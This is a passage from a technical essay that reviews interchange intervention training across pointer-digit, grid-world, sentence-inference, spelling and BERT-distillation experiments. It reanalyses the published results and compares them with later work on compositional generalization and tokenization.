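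The standard network's IIA of 88.80% on training data looks high for a network that never saw a swap. Geiger and colleagues take it as a sign that ResNet is modular by design, because convolutions keep information about different places apart. The score may say little beyond that. Imagine a network that answers correctly whenever the selected digit is one it has seen in that position, and wrongly otherwise. If all digits are equally common, this network gets about 92% of typed swaps right between training images. Between test images it gets about 17% right, because some typed swaps move a digit to a position where the network has seen it before. The standard network's 88.80% and 20.60% are close to both figures, so one could have roughly predicted its IIA from its ordinary behaviour. (The 99.47% for IIT without typing doesn't fit this calculation, so it presumably covers only swaps within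 the same position.)

### Where the generalization comes from

Geiger and colleagues describe this as a test of systematic generalization, meaning that a network has to learn the problem's general structure instead of memorizing many special cases. They conclude that IIT solves it and that typing is crucial. The table supports the claim about typing, but it also suggests a less impressive explanation for IIT's success.

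In all three methods that fail, the training answer is never a digit withheld from the selected position. This includes multi-task training, where four classifiers learn to name the digit in each quadrant, but the top-right classifier never receives a 1, 2 or 3. The three methods that succeed all include cases where the answer is a withheld digit, and the causal model supplies the correct answers. Internal swaps that exclude the withheld combinations of digit and position give 0.09%, while data augmentation, which adds those combinations without internal swaps, gives 90.90%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the labels for the withheld combinations.

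For this network, typed IIT and data augmentation are also nearly the same operation. The augmentation pastes a random quarter of one image over a random quarter of another. IIT does the same after one layer of filters, when each quadrant still depends almost entirely on its own quarter of the image. A value at the edge of a quadrant can be affected by at most five pixels of the neighbouring digit's area, and these are usually blank. The two methods are this similar only because each variable here has its own quarter of the image.

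IIT still scored three points higher. Geiger and colleagues' explanation is that augmentation reduces the difference between training and test data but leaves the training data skewed. That is true, since only about 8% of random pastes make a withheld digit the answer. But the same figure applies to random typed swaps, so skew alone can't explain the gap. The number of swapped examples or their weight in the loss might. The results for this task also come without any measure of how much they vary between training runs, so I would not — 

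on this evidence alone — read much into three points.

The result is still meaningful, because the typed swaps teach the network that a 3 has the same value in every position, which it had not learned from standard training. The test is also somewhat novel, because its images use new handwriting and have withheld digits in all three positions at once, while a single swap between training images introduces at most one. But only one digit in each test image affects the answer, so the network's main remaining task is to ignore the other two.

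A harder test would also keep some of the withheld pairs out of the swaps. For example, typed swaps could put a 1 or a 2 in the top right but never a 3, and the test would be whether the network can still read a 3 there. IIT without typing is the extreme case, in which no withheld pair ever appears, and it fails.

### Later work on pointers and missing combinations

The zeros in the table come from one network on one particularly unfavourable split, so they don't show that ordinary training can never produce a network that follows pointers. Zhang and colleagues had already found an exception in 2021. They replaced the images with sequences of numbers, made the answer depend on several neighbouring digits, and withheld certain combinations of those digits from training. Some training runs failed, but the networks that trained successfully got 100% on the withheld combinations. Each digit still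 appeared in every position during training, but next to other neighbours.

Other researchers have since varied the task. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reduces it to strings of bits to study mathematically what happens when one bit is constant during training but varies in the test. *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity* (2023) turns it into a chain in which each value points to the next until a stopping condition holds, so the number of steps differs between inputs.

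Ordinary training, without IIT, can also produce a mechanism for following such chains. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 450,000 short programs. A program might set *b* = 8, *q* = *b* and *z* = *q*, among irrelevant lines, and the network had to give the value of *z*. Accuracy stayed at 56% for a long stretch of training, as the network mostly gave the number from the first or second line. Accuracy later rose to over 99.9% on new programs. Interchange interventions showed the number moving along the chain from one variable to the next, although the network kept its earlier shortcuts for some programs. The new programs came from the same distribution as the training programs, so the experiment doesn't test withheld combinations.

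Two later papers on images support the view that the missing combinations matter most. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy at recognizing MNIST digits dropped by around 78% on unseen combinations. Training on more kinds of combination helped, while up to four times as much data of the same kind helped only a little. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports the same pattern for networks that generate images. When the training data included 75% of the combinations of colour and shape, the networks got both colour and shape right on every withheld combination.

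Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the training images in the pointer task contain 20 of the 30 possible pairs of digit and selectable position, and standard training still scores zero. In these images, the pointer reliably predicts which answers will not occur, and nothing in training penalizes the network for relying on this.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, used colour to mislead networks in a similar way. Each image has three digits, one of which is a pointer. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, any other pointer selects the right digit, and the network must say whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, large digits are reddish and small ones greenish. Convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images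 of the same kind, but because they had learned to use the colour, they gave the wrong answer for 26% of edits that recoloured or replaced a single digit. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error on edits fell to about 3%.

The same paper shows that changing the image is not always enough to tell whether a network uses a particular unit. Like the addition network that doesn't use its stored *a* + *b*, some of Khanzadeh and colleagues' networks have a unit that represents the pointer but doesn't affect the output. The output depends on the pointer through a separate path. Only overwriting the unit reveals this, because editing the image changes what enters both paths. ResNet18 has no such second path around the layer that Geiger and colleagues aligned, which is another reason pasting images worked almost as well as swapping internal states.

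## Grid-world commands and sentence inference: correct outputs versus correct structure

The other two case studies by Geiger and colleagues, both from 2022, involve language. In one, a recurrent network follows commands in a grid world, and in the other, BERT compares two sentences. Unlike ResNet18, these networks have paths to the output that bypass the aligned states, so they can do the task correctly and still fail the swaps.

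### Commands in a grid world

The grid-world task comes from *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021). An agent stands on a six-by-six grid among coloured shapes of different sizes. The network receives the grid and a command, such as "push the small red circle hesitantly", and must output the actions the agent should take. An answer counts as correct only if the whole sequence is correct.

ReaSCAN revises an older benchmark, gSCAN, in which a network could often find the target from only part of the command. In gSCAN's test of the phrase "yellow square", both words were necessary in only 62.7% of the examples. Wu and colleagues therefore made sure the grid also contains squares of other colours and yellow objects of other shapes, so a network that uses only one of the two words will often go to the wrong object.

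Geiger and colleagues trained a CNN-LSTM, the simpler of the two networks that Wu and colleagues had tested. A convolutional network reads the grid, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reads the command word by word. A second LSTM, the decoder, then writes the actions one at a time. The causal model solves the task in four steps:

| Step | Variables | Values | Aligned states |
|---|---|---|---|
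| Read the command | Size, colour and shape of the target | Small or big; four colours; circle, square or cylinder | The 75 numbers computed at the noun, 25 for each variable |
| Find the target and the agent | Two positions | Cells of the grid | None |
| Compare the positions | Horizontal and vertical distance | −5 to 5 | The decoder's 100 starting numbers, 50 for each variable |
| Write the actions | Output | Action sequences | The network's output |

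The decoder also has access to the encoded command and grid at every step, through a mechanism called attention. It could therefore locate the target without using the distances in its starting state, and the alignment does not prevent this.

Geiger and colleagues used commands without relative clauses and withheld four kinds of example from training:

| Split | Withheld from training | Test examples |
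|---|---|---|
| Novel colour | Commands containing "yellow square" | 7,195 |
| Novel size | Commands that refer to small cylinders | 7,227 |
| Novel direction | Targets to the southwest of the agent | 8,282 |
| Novel length | Sequences of more than 10 actions | 1,338 |

In the first two splits, the parts of the withheld phrase are familiar, since the training commands mention yellow circles and red squares about 6,100 times each. The other two splits require unfamiliar outputs. One has targets to the southwest, which take three left turns because the agent starts facing east, and the other has long sequences of 11 to 13 actions.

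### Scores on the four splits

Geiger and colleagues trained each version three times. The table gives the mean percentage of exactly correct sequences, with the spread between runs after the ± sign:

| Split and measure | Standard | Multi-task | IIT | IIT plus multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel colour, behavioural accuracy | 55.98 ± 6.31 | 76.91 ± 5.02 | 74.12 ± 6.00 | 80.37 ± 0.88 |
| Novel colour, IIA | 44.26 ± 2.76 | 68.42 ± 0.20 | 70.63 ± 9.33 | 70.73 ± 6.86 |
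| Novel size, behavioural accuracy | 41.67 ± 6.24 | 39.46 ± 7.68 | 65.65 ± 4.26 | 74.84 ± 0.04 |
| Novel size, IIA | 35.57 ± 2.64 | 45.83 ± 2.45 | 65.18 ± 2.84 | 75.34 ± 0.91 |
| Novel direction, behavioural accuracy | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 14.72 ± 3.54 |
| Novel direction, IIA | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 5.24 ± 3.07 | 11.79 ± 2.57 |
| Novel length, behavioural accuracy | 5.72 ± 3.44 | 9.05 ± 5.28 | 10.20 ± 6.08 | 25.82 ± 0.37 |
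| Novel length, IIA | 0.30 ± 0.21 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 4.75 ± 2.06 | 8.49 ± 1.53 |

The clearest evidence that the swaps help comes from the novel size split. Multi-task training uses the same causal model without swaps, and its behavioural accuracy on that split was no better than standard training's, while IIT added 24 points. On colour, multi-task training did about as well as IIT. The combined method has the highest mean in every row. Its IIA on colour is only a tenth of a point above that of IIT alone, far less than the spread between runs, although Geiger and colleagues describe its lead as wide on all four splits.

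The direction and length splits remain mostly unsolved. Even the best network gets about 85% of the southwest targets and 74% of the long sequences wrong. On long sequences, only 8.49% of swaps succeed (its IIA), so its correct outputs there are little evidence that it computes two distances and combines them as the causal model does.

The near-zero score of IIT alone on novel direction is surprising, because swaps can supply the withheld direction, southwest. Suppose the target is three cells east and two south in the base, and three west and one north in the source, which can both occur in training. Copying the horizontal half of the decoder's starting state from the source into the base gives "three west, two south". The causal model then outputs a southwest route: two left turns, three steps, another left turn and two steps. The IIT loss covers all pairs of training examples, so it includes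 pairs like this one. In the pointer task, by contrast, ordinary swaps could never supply a withheld digit.

Such a swap may train only the decoder on southwest routes. The part of the network that processes the grid still receives no grids with a target to the southwest, so it never has to compute a westward and a southward distance from the same grid. The classifiers in multi-task training give that part a more direct signal about each distance, but without swaps the decoder never has to produce a southwest route. This would explain why each method alone scores about zero while the two together reach 14.72%. However, this is only an inference from the scores, and the decoder's access to the grid through attention may also play a part.

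### Other networks on the same task

Better architectures without IIT improved accuracy on the colour and size splits more than IIT did. In 2021, Wu and colleagues had already tested a graph network that passes information between the objects on the grid, and it scored 92.25% on "yellow square" and 87.46% on "small cylinder". Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, reached 99.6% and 98.9% with a transformer. Both networks trained on ReaSCAN's full data, which includes longer commands and is about seven times as large as the training set for IIT. But the extra data can't be the main reason they did better, since the CNN-LSTM scored only about 50% on both splits after training on the same data.

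Sikarwar and colleagues also tried adding the number of the target's cell to the command. Accuracy rose to 99.9% on every split, so the difficulty lay in finding the target, not in walking to it. That conclusion doesn't carry over to the two hard splits in the IIT experiment, which test a new direction and a new length, because the standard ReaSCAN splits test neither. gSCAN does test both, and *Recursive Decoding* (2022) notes that all previous work had performed poorly on them and proposes a new decoding method. A later system, *NeSyCoCo* (2024), only identifies the target and leaves navigation to future work.

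### The relation between two verb phrases

In the third case study, the network reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from MQNLI, a synthetic dataset introduced in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019). Each sentence has one quantifier, such as "every" or "no", before its subject and another before its object, and may also contain "not", adjectives and an adverb. The template allows more than 10²⁶ different sentence pairs, according to a figure in Potts's 2022 talk on the method, *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*.

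MQNLI's designers wanted a test that was hard but fair. They define training data as fair if it covers every possible input to each function in the underlying algorithm. The grid world's direction split fails this standard because the step that writes the actions never receives a westward distance together with a southward one during training. In the hardest version of MQNLI, which Geiger and colleagues used, the training set has just enough information for a simple symbolic program to solve the whole test.

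BERT had come fairly close to solving the task before IIT. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues trained it to 88.5% on the test set, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM and 80.2% for a network built around the structure of these sentences. Swaps showed that BERT followed the causal model on part of the data. In 2022, they proposed that BERT would solve the task perfectly if it learned to fully represent the relation between matching phrases.

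They trained in one such relation. Their example is this pair, which the causal model labels a contradiction:

- Every baker happily eats some stale bread.
- Some angry baker does not eat some bread.

In this dataset, the second sentence means that at least one angry baker eats no bread. The causal model's only intermediate variable is the relation between the two verb phrases, "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". The first entails the second, since anyone who happily eats stale bread eats bread. The causal model combines this relation with the rest of each sentence, "every baker" and "some angry baker does not", to get the label.

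Now suppose the source has the phrases the other way round, with "eats some bread" in its first sentence and "happily eats some stale bread" in its second. Swapping in its relation reverses the direction of entailment. If every baker eats some bread, an angry baker may or may not happily eat some stale bread, so the causal model's answer changes from contradiction to neutral.

Zur's *Nested Hierarchical Structure with MQNLI* implements the full algorithm for these sentences in code, with 18 word positions, 14 intermediate variables and the final relation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to represent only one of the 14 variables, so even a perfect IIA does not show how BERT computes the others.

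### Six layers

BERT computes a list of 768 numbers for each word at each of its 12 layers. Geiger and colleagues aligned the variable with the list at the verb of the first sentence, "eats" in the example, and tried layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. From layer 6 onward, IIT brought both behavioural accuracy and IIA close to 100%. When the variable was aligned with the first few layers, BERT was less accurate on the task itself. In the later layers, adding the multi-task classifier improved the results.

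The failure in the early layers makes sense. The aligned state has to hold a relation that depends on up to ten words in two sentences, but each layer lets BERT combine information from different words only once. Aligning the relation with an early layer means the loss penalizes BERT for lacking it before there have been enough layers to compute it.

A high IIA is also harder to reach here than in the pointer task. A swap changes the state at one word and leaves the others unchanged, so the later layers could still use "stale" and "bread" to work out the original relation. To pass the swap, BERT has to take the relation from the one aligned state and ignore the other words.

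### Perfect labels with very low IIA

Geiger and colleagues also compared IIT with data augmentation on this task. The augmentation takes the verb phrases and their objects from the source and puts them into the base's sentences. With the source above, this produces "every baker eats some bread" and "some angry baker does not happily eat some stale bread". The causal model labels this pair neutral, the same label it gives after the swap. Augmentation therefore trains the network toward the same label as IIT, but by changing the input sentences instead of an internal state.

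Augmentation worked perfectly on the task itself, which Geiger and colleagues find unsurprising because the new sentences remove the gap between training and test data. But the augmented network's IIA was very low. Its labels were as good as those of the network trained with IIT, so testing its answers could not have revealed that it did not use the aligned state as the causal model specifies.

In the pointer task, augmentation had raised IIA to 92%. The difference probably comes from the alignment. A network that solved the pointer task had to use the aligned quadrants, whereas BERT can store a relation between phrases in many places, and augmentation does not push it to use the verb of the first sentence. The scoring may also matter. For MQNLI, Geiger and colleagues describe IIA as the share of cases in which the swap changes the network's output in the same way as it changes the causal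 model's. If they counted only swaps that should change the label, a network whose output does not depend on the aligned state would score close to zero.

*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes IIT as a kind of data augmentation that inserts new data directly into parts of the network, and says this might reduce the number of examples a network needs. This description fits the task scores on MQNLI, where the two methods do equally well, but it fits the IIA scores less well because only IIT controls where the network stores the relation.

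Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network needs IIT to be both accurate and interpretable on this task. The low IIA is evidence only that the augmented network does not store the relation in the one state they tested. It might store the same relation at another word, or spread it over several. In their 2021 analysis, for example, the best match for the relation between the two object phrases was at the object's adjective, in the fourth layer. Showing that the augmented network works differently from the causal model would require searching the rest of the network too.

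Such searches have since become easier. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, which learns the alignment by gradient descent and can find variables that are spread over many neurons. On both tasks in that paper, the learned alignments were at least as good as the best ones found by exhaustive search over separate groups of neurons, and one had an IIA of 100%. *PLOT* uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching one distribution to another, for the same search. But Zur still calls efficient search for the full alignment an open problem for a causal model as large as the one for MQNLI.

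### Choosing the location and the pairs

These tools need a trained network to search, so they can't choose the location for IIT in advance, and that choice can matter a lot. In the six-layer BERT, moving the variable up a few layers, with the same causal model, data and loss, changed the result from a clear drop in accuracy to a nearly perfect network. Geiger and colleagues saw a substantial effect in the grid world, but it is harder to judge because they published no comparison of locations there. Potts lists the choice of location among the open questions, and asks whether probes could help find good places for the swaps.

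The choice of pairs also mattered in the grid world, possibly because some swaps leave the command without a valid target. Suppose the base command is "walk to the red square" and the source command mentions a yellow circle. Swapping the colour changes the target to a yellow square, which is useful practice for the novel colour split, but only if the base's grid contains a yellow square. If it doesn't, the causal model can't supply a correct answer. Randomly drawn pairs will sometimes have this problem, which leaves the network with fewer useful swaps.

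In MQNLI, every swap has a definite answer because the relation between two phrases can always combine with the rest of the sentences. The risk is that a swap leaves the label unchanged, so Geiger and colleagues tried to choose sources that would make this less common.

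## Spelling inside a language model that reads word pieces

A language model that has to reverse a word or correct its spelling doesn't receive the word as letters. Before the model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into word pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, counted 22 different pieces in variants of this word that differ only in capitals, spaces and punctuation. The numbers don't show that "str" and "Str" contain the same letters, so a model has to infer the spelling of each piece from how people use it.

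Language models learn only partly which letters their word pieces contain. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained probes to tell whether a piece contains a given letter, using only its embedding, the list of numbers the model first uses to represent the piece. The probes' accuracy was 67.1% on BERT, 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on the larger GPT-J, compared with 50% for guessing.

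### Sixteen numbers for each letter

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, used IIT to give each letter of a word piece a fixed place in the model's internal state. They started from T5-small, a pre-trained model with 60 million weights. Its encoder processes the input in six layers, and its decoder produces the output in six more. After each encoder layer, every piece has a state of 512 numbers. Huang and colleagues aligned the piece's first letter with the first 16 numbers of the state after layer 1, its second letter with the next 16, and so on for up to 16 letters. The letters take up 256 numbers, leaving the other 256 for everything else about the piece.

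The simplest of their causal models reverses a string. For three letters it has three variables, $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$, and outputs them in the order $V_3 V_2 V_1$. Take "abc" as the base and "def" as the source, each as a single piece, and copy the source's first letter over the base's last:

| | Numbers 1–16 | Numbers 17–32 | Numbers 33–48 | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a | b | c | cba |
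| Source | d | e | f | fed |
| Base after the swap | a | b | d | dba |

The network still receives the piece "abc", but training now pushes it to write "dba". This is a typed intervention, as in the pointer task. If letters could only move between matching positions, the network could use one code for a *d* at the start of a piece and an unrelated code for a *d* at the end.

A training swap usually replaces several letters at once, up to eight in the single-word tasks, so the training includes joint swaps, which the three earlier case studies lacked. In the reversal task, a simple rule computes the correct answer for any string. Other tasks need a dictionary, and for those Huang and colleagues used a swap only if the resulting string was already in the training data with its answer. The swaps in those tasks therefore add no new labelled strings, unlike in the pointer task, where new combinations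 seemed to account for most of the improvement.

Training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. The finished model has no extra weights and costs the same to run.

### Six tasks

Two of the tasks, reversing a string and converting units by moving a decimal point ("1.23 m" to "123" centimetres), involve only the form of the string. Two more, unscrambling "tkneti" into "kitten" and correcting a misspelled word, require knowing English words. The last two also require context. One is correcting a misspelling using the words around it, so that "actuall" becomes "actual" in "the actuall name" but "actually" in "was actuall happy". The other is a word search, in which the model gets a definition and a row of letters, such as "color: augustmacaronihsilgneerg", and has to find the word hidden backwards, here "green".

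The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. "Unseen" means that the pieces in the test inputs never occurred in the training data for that task. The last two columns are for models that read single characters. The first is a version of T5-small that reads characters but writes pieces. The second is ByT5-small, a related model with 300 million weights that reads and writes bytes, which are single characters in English text.

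| Test | T5 | T5 with IIT | T5 reading letters | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, seen pieces | 49.29 | 59.72 | 53.42 | 99.22 |
| Reversal, unseen | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion, seen | 86.84 | 95.02 | 94.07 | 99.68 |
| Unit conversion, unseen | 65.00 | 67.65 | 79.08 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling, seen | 97.80 | 98.97 | 99.46 | 99.19 |
| Unscrambling, unseen | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 | 74.71 |
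| Single-word spelling, seen | 69.29 | 77.02 | 78.54 | 76.14 |
| Single-word spelling, unseen | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 | 80.08 |
| Spelling that depends on context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 | 33.66 |
| Word search, unseen | 24.07 | 61.27 | 85.74 | 68.62 |
| Word search, overlapping words and reworded definitions | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 | 57.52 |

IIT improves on plain T5 in every row. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 28.21 points on the five unseen tests (calculating it from the scores gives 27.6). Almost all of the gain comes from reversal, unscrambling and word search.

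IIT barely improves accuracy on the hardest word search. An analysis of the errors suggests that this is because IIT helps the model with spelling but not with understanding definitions. A correct answer must be hidden in the letters and fit the definition. IIT raised the share of answers that were hidden in the letters from 67.80% to 72.96%, but the share that fit the definition stayed at about 68%.

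### Inserting letters into unseen pieces

The large gains on unseen pieces depend on an extra step after training. Huang and colleagues ran the trained network on 2,000 training examples and averaged each letter's list of 16 numbers across them, which gave one standard list for *a*, one for *b*, and so on. When a test word contained unseen pieces, they replaced those with pieces from the training data and overwrote the letters' numbers with the standard lists for the test word's letters.

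Huang and colleagues use "stressed" as an example. They give the network the pieces of "smargana", which is "anagrams" backwards and also has eight letters. They then replace the first letter's numbers with the average *s*, the second's with the average *t*, and so on through the final *d*. The rest of the network should now output "desserts", even though its input was "smargana".

This can work because the swaps train the later layers to rely on the aligned numbers over whatever else the state contains about the piece. In each swap, the piece has one spelling and the aligned numbers indicate another, and the correct answer matches the numbers.

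On seen pieces, the network runs normally with nothing inserted, so training accounts for all of the improvement: about 10 points on reversal, 8 on unit conversion and on single-word spelling, and 1 on unscrambling, where plain T5 was already near 98%. Training also accounts for all of the 10-point gain on context-dependent spelling. On unseen pieces, the effects of training and insertion can't be separated exactly, because Huang and colleagues did not test the IIT network on them without the inserted letters. They do say that training alone provides no way to handle such pieces. The swaps teach the first layer to spell out the pieces in the training data, and a new piece may have nothing useful in its letter positions. Most of the 70-point gain on unscrambling therefore probably depends on the insertion, but the insertion would be useless without the training because plain T5 has no set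 position for each letter.

The comparison with plain T5 on unseen pieces is also a little unfair. Someone has to look up the spelling of "stressed" to know which averages to insert, so the IIT network receives the letters and plain T5 does not. The two models that read characters are a fairer comparison. On unscrambling, the IIT network comes within about two points of both, even though it learned to read pieces. On single-word spelling, it trails them by 16 points or more, and the insertion barely improves on plain T5. One possible reason is that the other 256 numbers still describe the substitute piece, and the network may need them more for this task.

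Huang and colleagues did not compare IIT with the multi-task method, which takes less computation. The tokenizer's list gives the spelling of every piece, so the multi-task method's added classifier could train on all of them, including those missing from the task data. This training might make the insertion step unnecessary, though the network could again store letters that don't affect its output.

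### Where models that read characters still win

Reading pieces is still a handicap on pure form tasks. ByT5 reverses 99.09% of the unseen strings, while the IIT network reverses 28.01%. Much of this gap comes from the output, because T5 also has to write its answer in pieces, and a reversed word rarely divides into familiar ones. When Huang and colleagues had T5 read pieces but write single letters, its accuracy on seen pieces doubled to 99.15% without any swaps. On unseen pieces this version got only 5.73%, and IIT with inserted letters raised that to 87.72%, so the later layers can use the inserted letters fairly well.

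Huang and colleagues report that IIT gives the best model on tasks that mix form, meaning and context, but its lead is narrow. It beats the letter-reading T5 by 1.3 points on context-dependent spelling and plain T5 by 0.7 points on the hardest word search. These figures are averages over training runs, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs. GPT-3, a far larger model that received only examples in its prompt, scored 78.40% on the same spelling test, well above the other models, but only 47.14% on the word search.

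### Are the letters really there?

Huang and colleagues also plotted the 16-number lists from a network trained on reversal, after reducing each list to two dimensions. Each dot represented one letter in a word piece, and dots for the same letter formed a cluster regardless of the letter's position. The vowels were near one another, and across the tasks *y* was mostly between the vowels and the consonants. The same plot for plain T5 showed no such pattern.

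The missing order in plain T5 is weak evidence, because the model wasn't trained to keep letters in those particular numbers and may hold them elsewhere. Clusters, like a successful probe, are no evidence that the network uses the letters. The tests on unseen pieces are better evidence of use. Each correct answer in those tests came after an intervention that replaced every letter of the piece, and Huang and colleagues inserted the same average for a letter at every position. They published no IIA, which would have measured use directly on ordinary swaps.

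### Letters in the models of 2025 and 2026

Later models are much better at spelling, but with odd gaps. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found that GPT-4o counted a given letter in a word correctly 89.45% of the time but gave the position of its first occurrence correctly only 64.65% of the time. Positions were harder to find inside longer pieces. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion weights, which leaves out the strongest models of 2026. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models gave the length of an English word correctly 97.7% of the time if it was a single piece, but only 46.2% if it had six or more. Reasoning raised the second figure to 75%. Words with more pieces also tend to be longer, which must explain some of the drop, since Uzan and Pinter found that word length predicted counting errors better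 than the number of pieces did. But where Larni and colleagues found a significant difference between words and random strings of the same lengths, the models usually did better on the random strings, which tokenizers cut into smaller pieces. This suggests that the pieces matter too.

Language models often already encode how their word pieces are spelled. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B can spell out 94.41% of its longer pieces letter by letter, although its embeddings reveal little beyond the first letter. The later layers reconstruct the rest. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 2 to 9 billion weights that had to classify, in one step, whether a letter occurs once, twice or three times in a word. Their accuracy was close to chance, yet probes could recover the right count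 from earlier layers. Swapping internal states traced the failure to a few components near the output that suppressed the correct answer, which is the kind of fault IIT was designed to correct.

Most efforts to improve spelling give the model the letters directly. Rabe and colleagues add a code for each letter to a piece's embedding and train from scratch. In a model with about 800 million weights, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but accuracy at reversing words stayed at 0% because the model wrote them forwards. Reversing words evidently requires more than access to the letters, and T5 had the advantage of being trained specifically to do it.

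Others drop word pieces altogether. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, converted the open 7-billion-weight model Olmo 3 to read bytes, using less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. Its score on *CUTE* (2024), a set of tests on spelling and editing letters, rose from 56.9% to 78.6%, with help from practice data in the style of the test. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained byte and word-piece models from scratch on roughly the same text. At 3 billion weights, the byte model scored 99.93% on *CUTE* and the word-piece model 80.83%. The byte model needs far more computation because its sequences are about four times as long, and word-piece models still predicted text better for the same amount of computation. That helps explain why all leading models still used word pieces when Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025.

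Nobody appears to have repeated the letter training on a model much larger than T5-small. In the closest work at larger scale, *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), Tang, Kim and colleagues trained eight language models, the main one with about a billion weights, to report the activity of their own neurons and other internal values. After ordinary fine-tuning the reports were accurate, but when the researchers overwrote a neuron's value, the report often did not change to match, so the model must have been estimating the value from other clues. Training on overwritten values fixed most of this and also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. This is not IIT in the strict sense, because the new values were random numbers and did not come from a second input. It does suggest that training under interventions can work in models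 much larger than T5-small, at least when the target is a single number that the researcher can read off directly.

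## Distilling BERT and explaining classifiers: a trained network as the target

All the applications so far involved tasks for which someone could write down an algorithm, which nobody can do for most of what language models do. The swap loss still works in these cases because it only needs a source of correct answers, and an existing network can supply them. The researcher makes a change, records how the existing network responds, and trains a new network to respond in the same way. Researchers have used this method to compress BERT and to explain classifiers' decisions.

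### A student that responds to swaps like its teacher

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger and more expensive one, the teacher. The usual recipe for BERT has three losses. The student has to predict hidden words in a text, give them the same probabilities as the teacher does, and end up with similar states in its last layer. Wu and colleagues objected that matching states in this way makes the student copy everything in them, whether or not it affects the output. They added a loss that compares effects:

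$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}}(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,x'} \mathrm{CE}\Big( T_{\Pi(H) \leftarrow x'}(x),\; S^{\theta}_{H \leftarrow x'}(x) \Big)
$$

This is the basic IIT loss with the teacher $T$ in place of the causal model. $S^\theta$ is the student, $H$ is one of its states, and $\Pi(H)$ is the set of teacher states aligned with it. The cross-entropy compares the two full probability distributions, not only the top answers.

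In the paper's illustration, the base is "I ate some …" and the source is "The water … solid", each with one word hidden. The swap copies the source's state at "water" over the base's state at "ate". The teacher then predicts "pizza" for the hidden word in the base, while the student predicts "salad". Training moves the student towards "pizza", which is the right answer only because the teacher gives it.

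In the earlier case studies, training adjusted a complicated network until a simple algorithm described it. Here, training instead adjusts the simpler model, the student, until it describes the teacher.

The teacher is the 12-layer BERT, and the students have six or three layers of the same width. Wu and colleagues tried three alignments between teacher and student layers. The full alignment pairs every student layer with a block of teacher layers, two per block for the six-layer student. The middle alignment pairs only the middle layer of each network. The late alignment pairs the student's first two layers with two layers near the top of the teacher. At each training step, the researchers chose one aligned layer at random and swapped the states at 30% of the words.

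The table gives results for six layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. The GLUE column is the average score over eight language-understanding tasks, and the SQuAD column is the percentage of questions about a passage that the model answers with exactly the right words.

| Training | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 ± 1.51 | 75.80 ± 0.42 | 70.23 ± 0.75 |
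| Swaps, middle alignment | 14.32 ± 0.12 | 76.71 ± 0.47 | 71.93 ± 0.31 |
| Swaps, late alignment | 14.93 ± 0.23 | 76.80 ± 0.34 | 71.47 ± 0.28 |
| Swaps, full alignment | 13.59 ± 0.25 | 76.67 ± 0.21 | 71.96 ± 0.29 |
| Full alignment, last-layer states also matched after swaps | 13.45 ± 0.19 | 77.14 ± 0.37 | 71.94 ± 0.31 |

The paper's headline gains of 1.77% on GLUE and 2.46% on SQuAD are relative. The absolute gains are 1.34 and 1.73 points, which are modest but larger than the spread between runs. Nearly half of the GLUE gain comes from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

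With three layers, perplexity fell from 29.51 to 24.85 and GLUE rose from 67.42 to 69.36. In the published version by Wu and colleagues, the baseline's exact-match score on SQuAD is almost certainly a copying error, because its entry, 26.04 with a spread of 0.93, is the same as the perplexity entry in the next row. That entry makes exact match appear to rise by more than 30 points, while the F1 score on the same questions, which gives partial credit, rose by about two points.

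Wu and colleagues also report that their student keeps 97% of the GLUE score of DistilBERT, the standard six-layer distillation of BERT, with 97% less training text. Their baseline without swaps keeps 95% on the same small dataset, so the swaps account for little of that saving. The swaps also required extra computation, and the baseline got no additional training to match it.

### What the student explains about the teacher

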